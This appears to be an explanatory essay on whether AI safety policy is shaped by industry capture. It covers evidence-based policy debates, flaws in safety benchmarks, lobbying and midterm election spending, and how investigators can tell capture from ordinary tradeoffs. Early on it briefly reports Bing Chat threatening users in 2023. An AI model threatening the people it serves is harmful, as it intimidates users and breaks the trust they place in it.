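Perhaps lawmakers should wait for better tests if the current ones are this unreliable. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, writing that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy".

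Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting can make the evidence harder to get, because companies hold so much of it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, since a plaintiff may later read the document to a jury. Without a legal duty to keep records, a company creates more evidence against itself the harder it looks for problems.

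Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the way industries delayed action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The resemblance proves less than it seems to, since people also ask for evidence when a danger is imaginary. They also point out that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that the original article didn't list. Those ties are a reason to examine the researchers' argument more closely, but they don't refute it.

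Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require the label now, because the label produces information. They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, third-party risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they found that the United States had fully put in place only one of the 15, a government AI institute. California has since required safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers.

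People who want to delay binding rules can argue that early rules may write the wrong tests into law, and research on benchmarks supports this argument. Suppose a law had required a score of 0.65 on the R-Judge benchmark. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69, enough to pass. Wang and colleagues found five real models that could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent but scored only between 0.30 and 0.57, so the law would have failed all five.

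Choosing a different test could reverse the verdict on a model. Llama 3.1 8B ranked safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge it correctly identified only 4% of the safe records as safe. AgentHarm measures how little of a harmful task a model completes, so a model too weak to finish the task also looks safe. Lawmakers would still have to decide which risks to test for. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% covered only risks that researchers already knew well, while 79% reduced safety to a pass rate.

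All this is a good argument against writing a named benchmark and a pass mark into a statute, but not against requiring developers to register their models or report incidents, since neither duty needs an agreed benchmark. Casper and colleagues concede that computing power is a crude way to decide which developers must register, but a mistake there only creates some extra paperwork. A mistaken pass mark could keep a safe model off the market or let a dangerous one through.

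Lauren Edelman's research poses a harder problem for them, because most of their 15 measures require documents, which employers were very good at producing. In response, they propose giving regulators the full versions and the public redacted ones, and letting courts compare a developer's records with those of its peers. This would work only if the courts read the records more critically than many judges read anti-harassment policies.

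### Which release would have gone differently?

One practical way to judge any safety practice, without guessing at the company's motives, is to ask which release decisions it changed. It changed a decision if it led the company to cancel or delay a release, limit who could use the model, or fix something first.

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests. A card might include a high score on BBQ Disambiguated, a set of questions whose answers are clear from the text. BBQ includes these questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones that test for bias. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has nevertheless presented the score as a safety metric, although it correlates with capability at 76.8%. The score probably changed nothing unless the developer had decided beforehand what score would stop the release. The card might also describe an attack that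 testers found, the retraining that followed, and a second test in which the attack failed. Without the first test, the developer would have released the version that was vulnerable to the attack.

Sometimes a safety test leads to no action for a good reason. The model may have been safe, or the developer may have fixed the model's faults early because it expected a hard test. Outsiders often can't tell whether either is true. Yew and Judge note that Britain's AI Security Institute, citing security and intellectual property, often doesn't publish its results or disclose whether companies acted on them.

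The effect of a voluntary commitment can change with time. When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it stated that the policy "will not alter current uses of Claude". But the policy's commitments were conditional, and they could affect a later model that reached one of the policy's danger thresholds. Anthropic could then add the promised protections, hold the model back, or rewrite the threshold. To tell which it did, a reader needs the version of the policy that was in force before the test results came in.

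## How does industry influence reach the people who make AI policy?

A company's argument that safety tests make a law unnecessary matters only if officials hear and believe it. Companies can make the argument to officials in meetings or written comments, have a professor or journalist make it for them, or help elect people who already agree. Researchers have studied these channels through interviews, news reports and public comments, and have learned much more about how companies try to influence policy than about whether they succeed.

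### What policy experts described

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people at universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, plus one current and one former congressional staffer. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most in AI.

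| Channel | What it involves | Interviews naming it as important |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money and access to computers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only the flattering ones | 9 |
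| Status | Officials deferring to the industry's expertise or prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping news coverage, for instance with sponsored content | 7 |

Companies set the agenda by telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, holding workshops on which harms deserve attention, and offering their own voluntary practices as a model for the law. Some also steer the discussion towards engineering details. The former staffer compared debating these details with companies to arguing with the military about statistics that it knows far better and mostly produces itself. None of this has to be dishonest, and Wei and colleagues note that agenda-setting isn't always harmful.

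Lobbyists get meetings partly because refusing looks rude. Wei and colleagues quote an expert at a research organisation who said that elected officials "kind of have to meet with" lobbyists. They also cite a finding by the campaign group Public Citizen that industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

A company can capture academics without changing anyone's mind, by funding professors who already share its views or inviting them onto advisory boards. Their opinions then have more influence than those of equally honest colleagues. Academics who study large models may also need a company's computers, which gives them a reason to choose questions useful to the company.

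In seven interviews, experts described influence through status. This is a form of cultural capture, in which influence comes from shared background, social ties or prestige, without any bargain. One expert thought politicians wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". But nobody suggested that officials had come to identify with the AI industry, as some scholars think bank regulators did with finance before the 2008 crisis.

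The experts disagreed about the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and the companies it regulates. Some saw no major problem yet, while others expected one as soon as binding rules existed, because whoever wrote the rules would be valuable to the companies that had to comply. Two experts separately brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

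Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, although many worried about how much influence companies had. Companies using rules against their competitors came up in only three interviews. One economist said that barriers to entry hardly matter when training a single model costs a billion dollars.

The table counts the interviews in which interviewees named a channel as important, not how much the channel changed policy. The sample wasn't random, and the table may have prompted some answers. The interviews are also dated: donations and gifts were named as an important channel in only four, but by November 2026 the two main AI funding networks were among the biggest single-issue outside spenders in the US elections.

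### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to map the channels more fully. They sorted 27 "capture mechanisms" into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, avoidance of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two researchers then read each of 100 news articles and marked every mechanism they found, and the team recorded 249 instances in all.

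The researchers drew 25 articles at random from 100 that experts had collected as relevant to the subject. They took another 75 articles from Reuters, from three periods around international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the expert-collected articles and 3% of the Reuters articles, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%. Both sets covered the same industry, so these rates depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles.

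News coverage would be a poor measure of industry influence even with a perfect sample. If one company runs a noisy advertising campaign against a bill that passes anyway, and another obtains an exemption over a private dinner, ten articles might cover the campaign and none the dinner. Counting articles would then miss the only influence that changed a rule.

Some of the mechanisms also fall outside capture as Wei and colleagues define it. Avoidance of the law, the most common category after influence over debate, includes breaches of copyright, privacy and labour law. A company can do serious harm by breaking copyright law without influencing a policymaker. Another mechanism is a government adopting the industry's framing, but officials can believe that regulation slows innovation even if no company persuaded them.

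The researchers also found it hard to decide what counted. Before discussing their answers, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles, shared at least one in another 44, and shared none in 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on.

Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and write that it doesn't try to quantify how much capture occurs or identify its causes. It is therefore weak support for their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist for investigators, and the study is also a record of the arguments in circulation. Forty-nine of the articles contained at least one argument that the researchers regarded as a justification for capture. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape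 (15), which fits the emphasis on agenda-setting in the earlier interviews.

### Who gives regulators the evidence?

US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, and consider them before making the rule final. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described how well-resourced companies can exploit this process by submitting so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else. She called this information capture, a term that also covers influence gained by controlling the information a regulator needs.

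If AI companies were using comments this way, their comments should contain more technical evidence than other people's. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 40 federal dockets (the public files on proposed rules or requests for information) from ten agencies. They removed very short submissions, duplicates from mass campaigns and some other material, which reduced the 13,698 comments to 2,664. They then used language models to find the sources each comment cited, and estimated how many citations each type of commenter would supply in a comment of the same typical length.

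| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Expected citations in a typical-length comment |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Businesses also mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that the comments alone offer little evidence of information capture.

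They had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. About half of the business comments cited something from the commenter's own organisation, but this share was not reliably different from that of other groups. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and of these, ten were businesses and thirteen were civil society groups.

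Comparing comments of equal length is a fair way to judge how well commenters support their claims, but it is less suited to detecting whether industry is submitting an overwhelming volume of material. In the study's model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, so a business that wrote twice as much as a university would supply roughly as many. Trade associations also complicate the comparison, because they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies give their own views while their associations supply the legal argument.

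These results also don't contradict Wei and colleagues' interviews. Their experts were mostly worried about companies withholding information, and only one interview mentioned companies overwhelming officials with it. A developer that withholds an alarming test result adds no extra citations to a docket, and might even seem to have little information to offer.

A record of who supplied which evidence can show whether a company backed its public claims with sources, and whether an agency heard from only one side. Tran and colleagues point out that businesses cited little while the industry was calling for "evidence-based" policy. This is awkward for the industry, though a developer may have no published source for what it knows about its own model.

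Researchers can't tell from the record whether an official read a source, believed it or changed a rule because of it. Tran and colleagues had no outcomes to compare, because many of the dockets haven't led to a regulation. Findings on other rules are mixed. The early studies that Tran and colleagues review found little sign of disproportionate business influence, while later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others did find it. Even an agency's citation of a comment is weak evidence that the comment influenced the rule. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, and Love thinks they do so because it helps them defend the rule in court.

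### What companies spend on lobbying

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. In the first quarter of 2026, those three companies, together with Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, employed 307 lobbyists (Fortune, 2026), more than one for every two members of Congress.

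Specialist AI companies' lobbying spending started low but is growing quickly. Federal filings for July to September 2026 list quarterly records of $2.15 million for the chipmaker Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). With the first-half figures reported by the Financial Times, the nine-month totals are $5.64 million for Anthropic and $3.75 million for OpenAI. Anthropic had spent more by the end of June than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

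These totals are hard to compare. Nvidia reports under the tax code's definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law. Larger companies also lobby on many issues besides AI. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, but its interests in Washington also included content moderation, privacy and digital taxes, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

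The filings list the subjects a company lobbied on, but not what it wanted. OpenAI lobbied on security evaluations of its most advanced models, frameworks for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. A company pressing for a stronger government tester could describe its work in the same words as one pressing for a weaker tester. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) also cautions that a declared expense doesn't show that any public decision changed.

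Some critics make claims that the filings can't support. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, said in an interview relayed by Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) that the industry had resoundingly lost its fight to have Congress block state AI laws. But she also said the industry's lobbying was why soft federal signals prevailed over enforceable rules. She may be right, but the Trump administration had favoured a light federal framework and could have arrived at the same policy with much less lobbying.

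### Election money on both sides

The largest sums have gone into elections, mainly through super PACs, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money but may not coordinate this spending with candidates. Two rival networks dominated AI-related spending in the 2026 midterms.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by its affiliate Public First Action, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic stipulated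 that its donations to the affiliated nonprofit could not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to a Bloomberg story that NDTV Profit ran as *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Stan, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White, gives a lower total of $79 million for AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. State contests may explain part of the gap, since Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race.

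So the side that wanted stricter rules spent at least as much through these networks as its opponents did. This conflicts with a remark in Infobae by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, that all the money is on the side of no regulation. Counting the investors' other political donations changes the balance. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle and the Brockmans $50 million, both mostly to Republican causes. But donors on that scale usually care about more than AI, and these amounts overlap with what they gave Leading the Future.

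The super PAC Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Such payments can make it hard to tell who ultimately received the money and for what.

Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 had won and two were in uncalled races when Bloomberg reported the results. Public First won ten of 17. Leading the Future's win rate is weak evidence that it changed results, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning without its help can expect 38 victories even if it has no effect. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

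When money did go into a prominent general election race, it didn't always work. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. In Florida, Byron Donalds won the governorship with the network's help but came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

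Spending on a safe seat may still make sense if the aim is access to the winner. Bloomberg noted that stopping or diluting a federal law is much easier than passing one, since a bill must pass both houses of Congress and escape a veto. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents therefore need only 41 senators to block a bill, which gives capture that weakens regulation an advantage over attempts to secure new rules.

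### The New York primary

Nearly half of what the two networks spent in the primaries went to one contest, the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and a sponsor of the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. In November 2025, Leading the Future made him its first announced target. The network argued that laws like his would slow American progress and help China, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025).

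Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, working from election filings, counts $21.3 million spent on the race, out of $50.7 million in all primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June.

The industry's attacks on Bores may have cost him the seat, or they may have brought him the attention and money that lifted him to second place. He was far from the front of a crowded field when the attacks began, and they gave his campaign a boost, according to *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). His supporters then outspent his attackers by nearly two to one. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so even if the attacks decided the race, they didn't obviously give the industry a friendlier member of Congress.

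The spending could have mattered more for politicians who weren't on the ballot in New York. A legislator who sees $8 million spent against a colleague may decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and no filing would record that decision. A threat of spending may work without a large payment. In 2023 Andreessen and Horowitz's firm announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

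Leading the Future borrowed its approach from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily in 2024 and gained a reputation for ending political careers. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues that this reputation was mostly marketing and that evidence of Fairshake swinging elections is weak. But even an undeserved reputation can frighten legislators.

In this case the attack also produced a backlash. After the primary, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million amid protests from OpenAI's employees. The investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he wouldn't give again. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than the industry's money.

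In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election finance rules, had told Scripps News that the money was "absolutely working" and would pay off once the new Congress took office. That Congress doesn't sit until January 2027, so its votes can't yet test either view.

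## What evidence separates capture from an ordinary policy tradeoff?

Lobbying reports and election filings show that companies tried to influence policy. Proving capture is harder, because an agency that honestly weighs costs and benefits can make the same decision as one that is doing a company a favour.

### What an accuser has to prove

In their introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss ask three things of anyone who alleges capture:

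- a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could show to be mistaken
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

A model of the public interest is useful only if someone could show it to be wrong, which rules out "The agency should keep people safe." A better one is "The agency should not clear an AI model until outside testers have spent two weeks failing to break its safeguards," because a critic could argue that two weeks is too short or that the delay does more harm than good.

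Daniel Carpenter suggests a benchmark in an essay that ProMarket republished. If a legislature has passed a law and the courts have upheld it, an investigator can ask whether the agency followed the law's purpose or the industry's preferences. This works only if the law itself is sound, because an agency that faithfully enforces a law written by lobbyists would pass the test. Carpenter's chapter on detecting capture therefore has separate indicators for capture of the statute and capture of the agency, as Martin Lodge explains in *Regulatory Capture Recaptured* (2014). The benchmark is also of little help in judging bodies that test AI models under voluntary agreements, because those bodies have few legal duties.

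A policy change can help both the industry and the public. Suppose a draft safety rule would cost society 30 units and bring benefits of 20. After heavy lobbying, the agency adopts a milder rule that costs 5 and brings benefits of 15. The industry saves 25, and the public is also better off because the rule's net value rises from −10 to 10. But if the draft's benefits were really 50, its net value was 20, and the lobbying cut that in half. The companies did the same things and saved the same amount in both cases, so whether this was capture depends entirely on the estimate of the draft's benefits.

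Even famous cases don't clearly meet the standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator that Stigler criticised, probably comes closest in the United States. In 1975 a Justice Department official told a Senate subcommittee that regulators with broad discretion had generally used it to favour the companies they regulated. But Carpenter and Moss find it hard to prove that the airlines' own actions caused the board's policy.

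### Why agreement with industry proves little

In a 1975 note, Stigler proposed a much easier method, advising economists to infer a regulation's intended effects from its actual effects. By this reasoning, a rule was probably meant to benefit whoever gained from it. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them.

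Carpenter and Moss give two examples of capture being inferred from evidence that has other explanations. In 1987 Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that US workplace safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in Southern states, and called the rules "predatory". But a filter that costs $1 million burdens a small factory more than a large one, whatever the reason for requiring it. In 1992 W. Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to cotton dust limits once they had met them, and suggested that the firms now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits might also have lasted because the public liked them, or because American rules are hard to change.

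*Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter, 2014) lists reasons other than capture why a decision may match an industry's wishes. The agency may be representing people with a legitimate stake in the industry or giving sensible weight to differences between firms, or the industry and the public may want the same thing.

Similarly, contact between officials and companies is weak evidence of capture. Reiss (2014) points out that a close relationship can give an agency better information, improve compliance and prevent unintended harm. An agency that never spoke to AI developers would probably write worse rules for them.

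Accusations of capture aren't much better as evidence. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, asked interest groups about 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. Groups involved in the same decision disagreed about whether it was captured, even when Yackee gave them a common definition. Those that hadn't got what they wanted were more likely to say it was. These groups may sometimes have been right, since a group that loses to a captured agency has good reason to complain. Wei and colleagues also warn that calling AI policy captured while the debate continues can be premature.

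### What the rival explanations predict

If agreement with industry fits both capture and its rivals, an investigator needs to find something on which they differ.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What capture predicts instead |
|---|---|---|
| Honest weighing of costs | Officials state the risk they are accepting, and use the same weights when industry loses | Costs to industry count for more than equal costs to the public |
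| Scientific uncertainty | The agency tightens its policy when better evidence of danger arrives | The agency keeps finding reasons to doubt that evidence |
| Political control | Policy follows orders from elected leaders, and changes when they do, even if industry objects | Policy follows the industry's wishes, even when leaders change |
| Lack of money or legal power | The agency asks for more, and does better when it gets it | The agency stays lenient even when it could easily act |
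| Shared ideology | Officials held their views before companies approached them, and apply them when companies object | Officials abandon their principles when a company asks for help |

In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* (The Regulatory Review), Coglianese adds laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence to the possible causes of bad policy. These are easy to mistake for capture. A lazy agency, for example, does very little, which companies often prefer. But it should also be slow to issue the permits companies are waiting for. If an agency issues permits quickly but rarely inspects anything, laziness is a poor explanation.

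Some of the rival explanations can also involve capture. A president may order an agency to relax a rule because donors asked for it, so an investigator has to find out why the president gave the order. Carpenter and Moss suggest that deregulation is less likely to count as capture when elected leaders openly bring it about than when an agency acts on its own, because voters have had a chance to approve or reject it.

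Similarly, they count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and companies deliberately worked to produce it for their own benefit. An official who has believed in light regulation since university wasn't captured by a company she met last month, though the company may have helped her get the job.

### Studies that measured influence

The best evidence on the revolving door comes from the US patent office, which makes hundreds of thousands of similar decisions. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over one million patent applications to the officials who examined them and to the firms that later hired some of those officials. The employers were mostly law firms that file applications for inventors. Examiners work in specialised units that distribute applications more or less at random, so they had little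 chance to choose easy cases from firms they liked.

In simplified form, the study estimated this equation:

*grant* = *controls* + *β* × *H*

Here *grant* is 1 if the examiner granted the patent and 0 if the applicant gave up, and *H* is 1 if the firm that applied later hired that examiner. So *β* is how much more likely a grant is when the firm later hires the examiner. The strictest version controlled for each examiner's overall leniency and each firm's overall success in getting patents, so neither could produce a positive *β* by itself.

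Depending on the controls, *β* was between 8.5 and 11.9 percentage points, which means that examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. This could still have an innocent explanation. An examiner might see excellent applications from a firm, approve them on their merits, and then want to work there. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked for patterns that this story wouldn't predict:

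- Examiners who later left were also about 5 percentage points more likely to grant patents to other firms in the same postal area as their future employer, which might have offered them jobs too.
- The advantage for future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong private hiring and 7.4 points in weak years.
- Examiners who later left favoured firms near the colleges they had attended, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed did not.
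- Patents granted to future employers received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, a common if rough measure of quality.

The citations matter most for the public interest. If the examiners' future employers had simply submitted better applications, other inventors should have cited their patents at least as often. They cited them less often, so the examiners seem to have applied a lower standard.

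This is about as strong as evidence of influence gets, yet it doesn't clearly meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. The law firms liked to hire former examiners, but the study doesn't show that they did so to obtain lenient decisions. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that no secret deal is necessary, since an examiner may avoid annoying a potential employer. The result fits Wei and colleagues' definition more easily, because it doesn't require proof of intent.

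This also doesn't mean governments should ban such moves. Patents from examiners who later left received roughly 6–9% more citations overall than their colleagues' patents, so with a ban, the office might lose some of its better staff.

In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) object that earlier studies, including the one on patents, identify revolving-door officials only after they have left government. Leniency may attract job offers, or companies may hire officials who already favoured business. The patent study's controls for each examiner's general generosity answer part of this objection.

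Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied a rule that affects US officials while they are still in government. Senior officials may not contact their former agency on behalf of a new employer for a year after leaving, but this ban applies only if their basic salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Officials who want to keep a private career open therefore have a reason to earn slightly less. Using records of 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021, the researchers found suspicious clusters of salaries just below the threshold in 33 agencies. They estimate that 49% of regulators in these agencies responded to the incentive, giving up 7.4% of their potential pay.

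The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, was exempt from the ban until 2013, and the clustering appeared there only afterwards. Once the ban applied, SEC lawyers above the threshold had worse job prospects outside the agency, and they increased their enforcement activity. This is good evidence that the prospect of a private job had made them more lenient, but weaker evidence that the public had suffered, because more enforcement isn't always better.

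Job prospects can also make officials tougher, if employers want people who have shown they can win hard cases. Tabakovic and Wollmann mention earlier research in which law firms defending companies against the SEC hired its harsher prosecutors. Michael Smallberg, an investigator who had studied the agency's revolving door, told The New York Times that this research covered only litigators, whereas former employees often contacted the agency long before litigation. Both results could be right, since a reputation for toughness may be worth more in court than in a private meeting about whether to open an investigation.

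#### Testing capture against fear of criticism

Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, compared capture directly with a rival explanation. US state commissions decide how much electric utilities may charge. When a utility's costs fall, the commission can open a review and cut its prices. Leaver considered two reasons why a commissioner might leave the utility alone, which were bribery, broadly understood, and fear that the utility would publicise her mistakes and damage her reputation with future employers or professional peers.

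If the problem is bribery, longer terms for commissioners should mean fewer reviews when costs are falling, because a utility gets more for its money from a commissioner who will stay in office longer. If the problem is fear of criticism, longer terms should mean more reviews, because commissioners can worry less about their next job.

Leaver found that moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average, and by about 12 points for utilities with the lowest operating costs. An extra year in the term was also associated with lower residential electricity prices, worth around $20 a year to the average household.

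Leaver concludes that the data soundly reject the capture hypothesis, but they reject only capture by something like bribery. In the rival model, the utility still gets its way by threatening to embarrass the commissioner. Wei and colleagues' definition could count that as capture through a private threat if it leaves the public worse off. The study is still a good example of method because Leaver worked out where the explanations' predictions differed and then checked the data on those points.

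Researchers can't yet run a study like the patent one on AI oversight. By a standard calculation, detecting a gap of 8.5 percentage points with reasonable reliability would take roughly 500 decisions about officials' future employers and 500 about other firms. CAISI had announced only about 40 evaluations by May 2026, and nobody assigned those models to testers at random. Evidence of capture in AI will have to come mostly from documents and witnesses in individual cases.

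### What to look for in a single case

Carpenter complains in ProMarket that nobody has agreed on the warning signs of capture. He thinks courts are poorly placed to judge it. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, have the powers to trace industry influence, but he worries that they are already too busy. An investigator with access to an agency's files could look for several kinds of evidence that distinguish capture from at least some other explanations.

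The clearest warning sign is a private finding that contradicts a public statement. Suppose testers report in writing that a safeguard failed, and the agency then announces that the product is safe. Officials who accept a risk for the sake of a benefit can admit that the risk exists, so an honest tradeoff doesn't explain the contradiction. Neither does scientific uncertainty, if the testers were confident. But the agency may have been following political orders or protecting its own reputation, so an investigator still needs evidence that a company was involved.

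Managers overrule their staff even in agencies that nobody has captured. Technical staff may be responsible for one danger, while the manager also has to consider cost and delay. So even if managers nearly always overrule staff in the industry's favour, that may only mean the staff are cautious. The evidence of capture is stronger if the managers never answered the technical objection, or if they changed their minds after a call from the company without learning anything new.

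An agency can treat everyone alike and still make corrections that mostly favour industry. Suppose it makes 100 mistakes, of which 50 hurt companies and 50 help them. Companies notice and challenge 40 of the mistakes that hurt them, while outsiders notice and challenge only 5 of the mistakes that help companies. If the agency corrects every mistake that anyone challenges, 40 of its 45 corrections (89%) will favour industry, so this pattern alone doesn't show capture. Investigators should compare how often the agency corrects the mistakes each group reports. If it corrects 36 of the 40 that companies report but only 1 of the 5 that outsiders report, the rates are 90% and 20%. That gap is much more suspicious, although five complaints is a small number.

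The patent study's key evidence was a difference in how similar firms were treated. Unequal treatment can have innocent causes, such as the familiarity with established firms that Carpenter modelled in *Protection without Capture*. It also does not help detect weakening capture that benefits a whole industry, because an agency can be equally lenient with every AI developer.

The timing of lobbying helps identify capture mainly when investigators have drafts of the decision. Companies ask for meetings when they know a decision is coming, so a meeting shortly beforehand is normal. If 90% of uncaptured decisions follow such a meeting, the meeting is only about 1.1 times as likely under capture (1 ÷ 0.9), even if every captured decision follows one. The timing is stronger evidence if the draft was strict before the meeting and lenient afterwards, with the company's wording in it and no new evidence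 in between. If the agency softened the draft before the company contacted it, the timing counts against capture, at least through that contact.

### Weighing the evidence: an invented example

Carpenter and Moss accept that citizens and policymakers will almost always have to judge capture from inconclusive evidence. One way to do this is to use Bayes' rule, which starts with the odds that capture occurred and multiplies them by how many times more likely each new piece of evidence is with capture than without it.

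Suppose that before examining a decision, an investigator puts the odds of capture at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The investigator then finds that the rule matches what the industry requested. If such a match occurs in 80% of captured decisions and 50% of others, it is 1.6 times as likely under capture. The odds become 1.6 to 4, so the match raises the probability of capture only from 20% to 29%.

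The investigator then learns that the agency suppressed a finding that contradicted its decision. If this happens in 60% of captured decisions and 10% of others, it is 6 times as likely under capture. The odds of capture rise to 9.6 to 4, a probability of about 71%.

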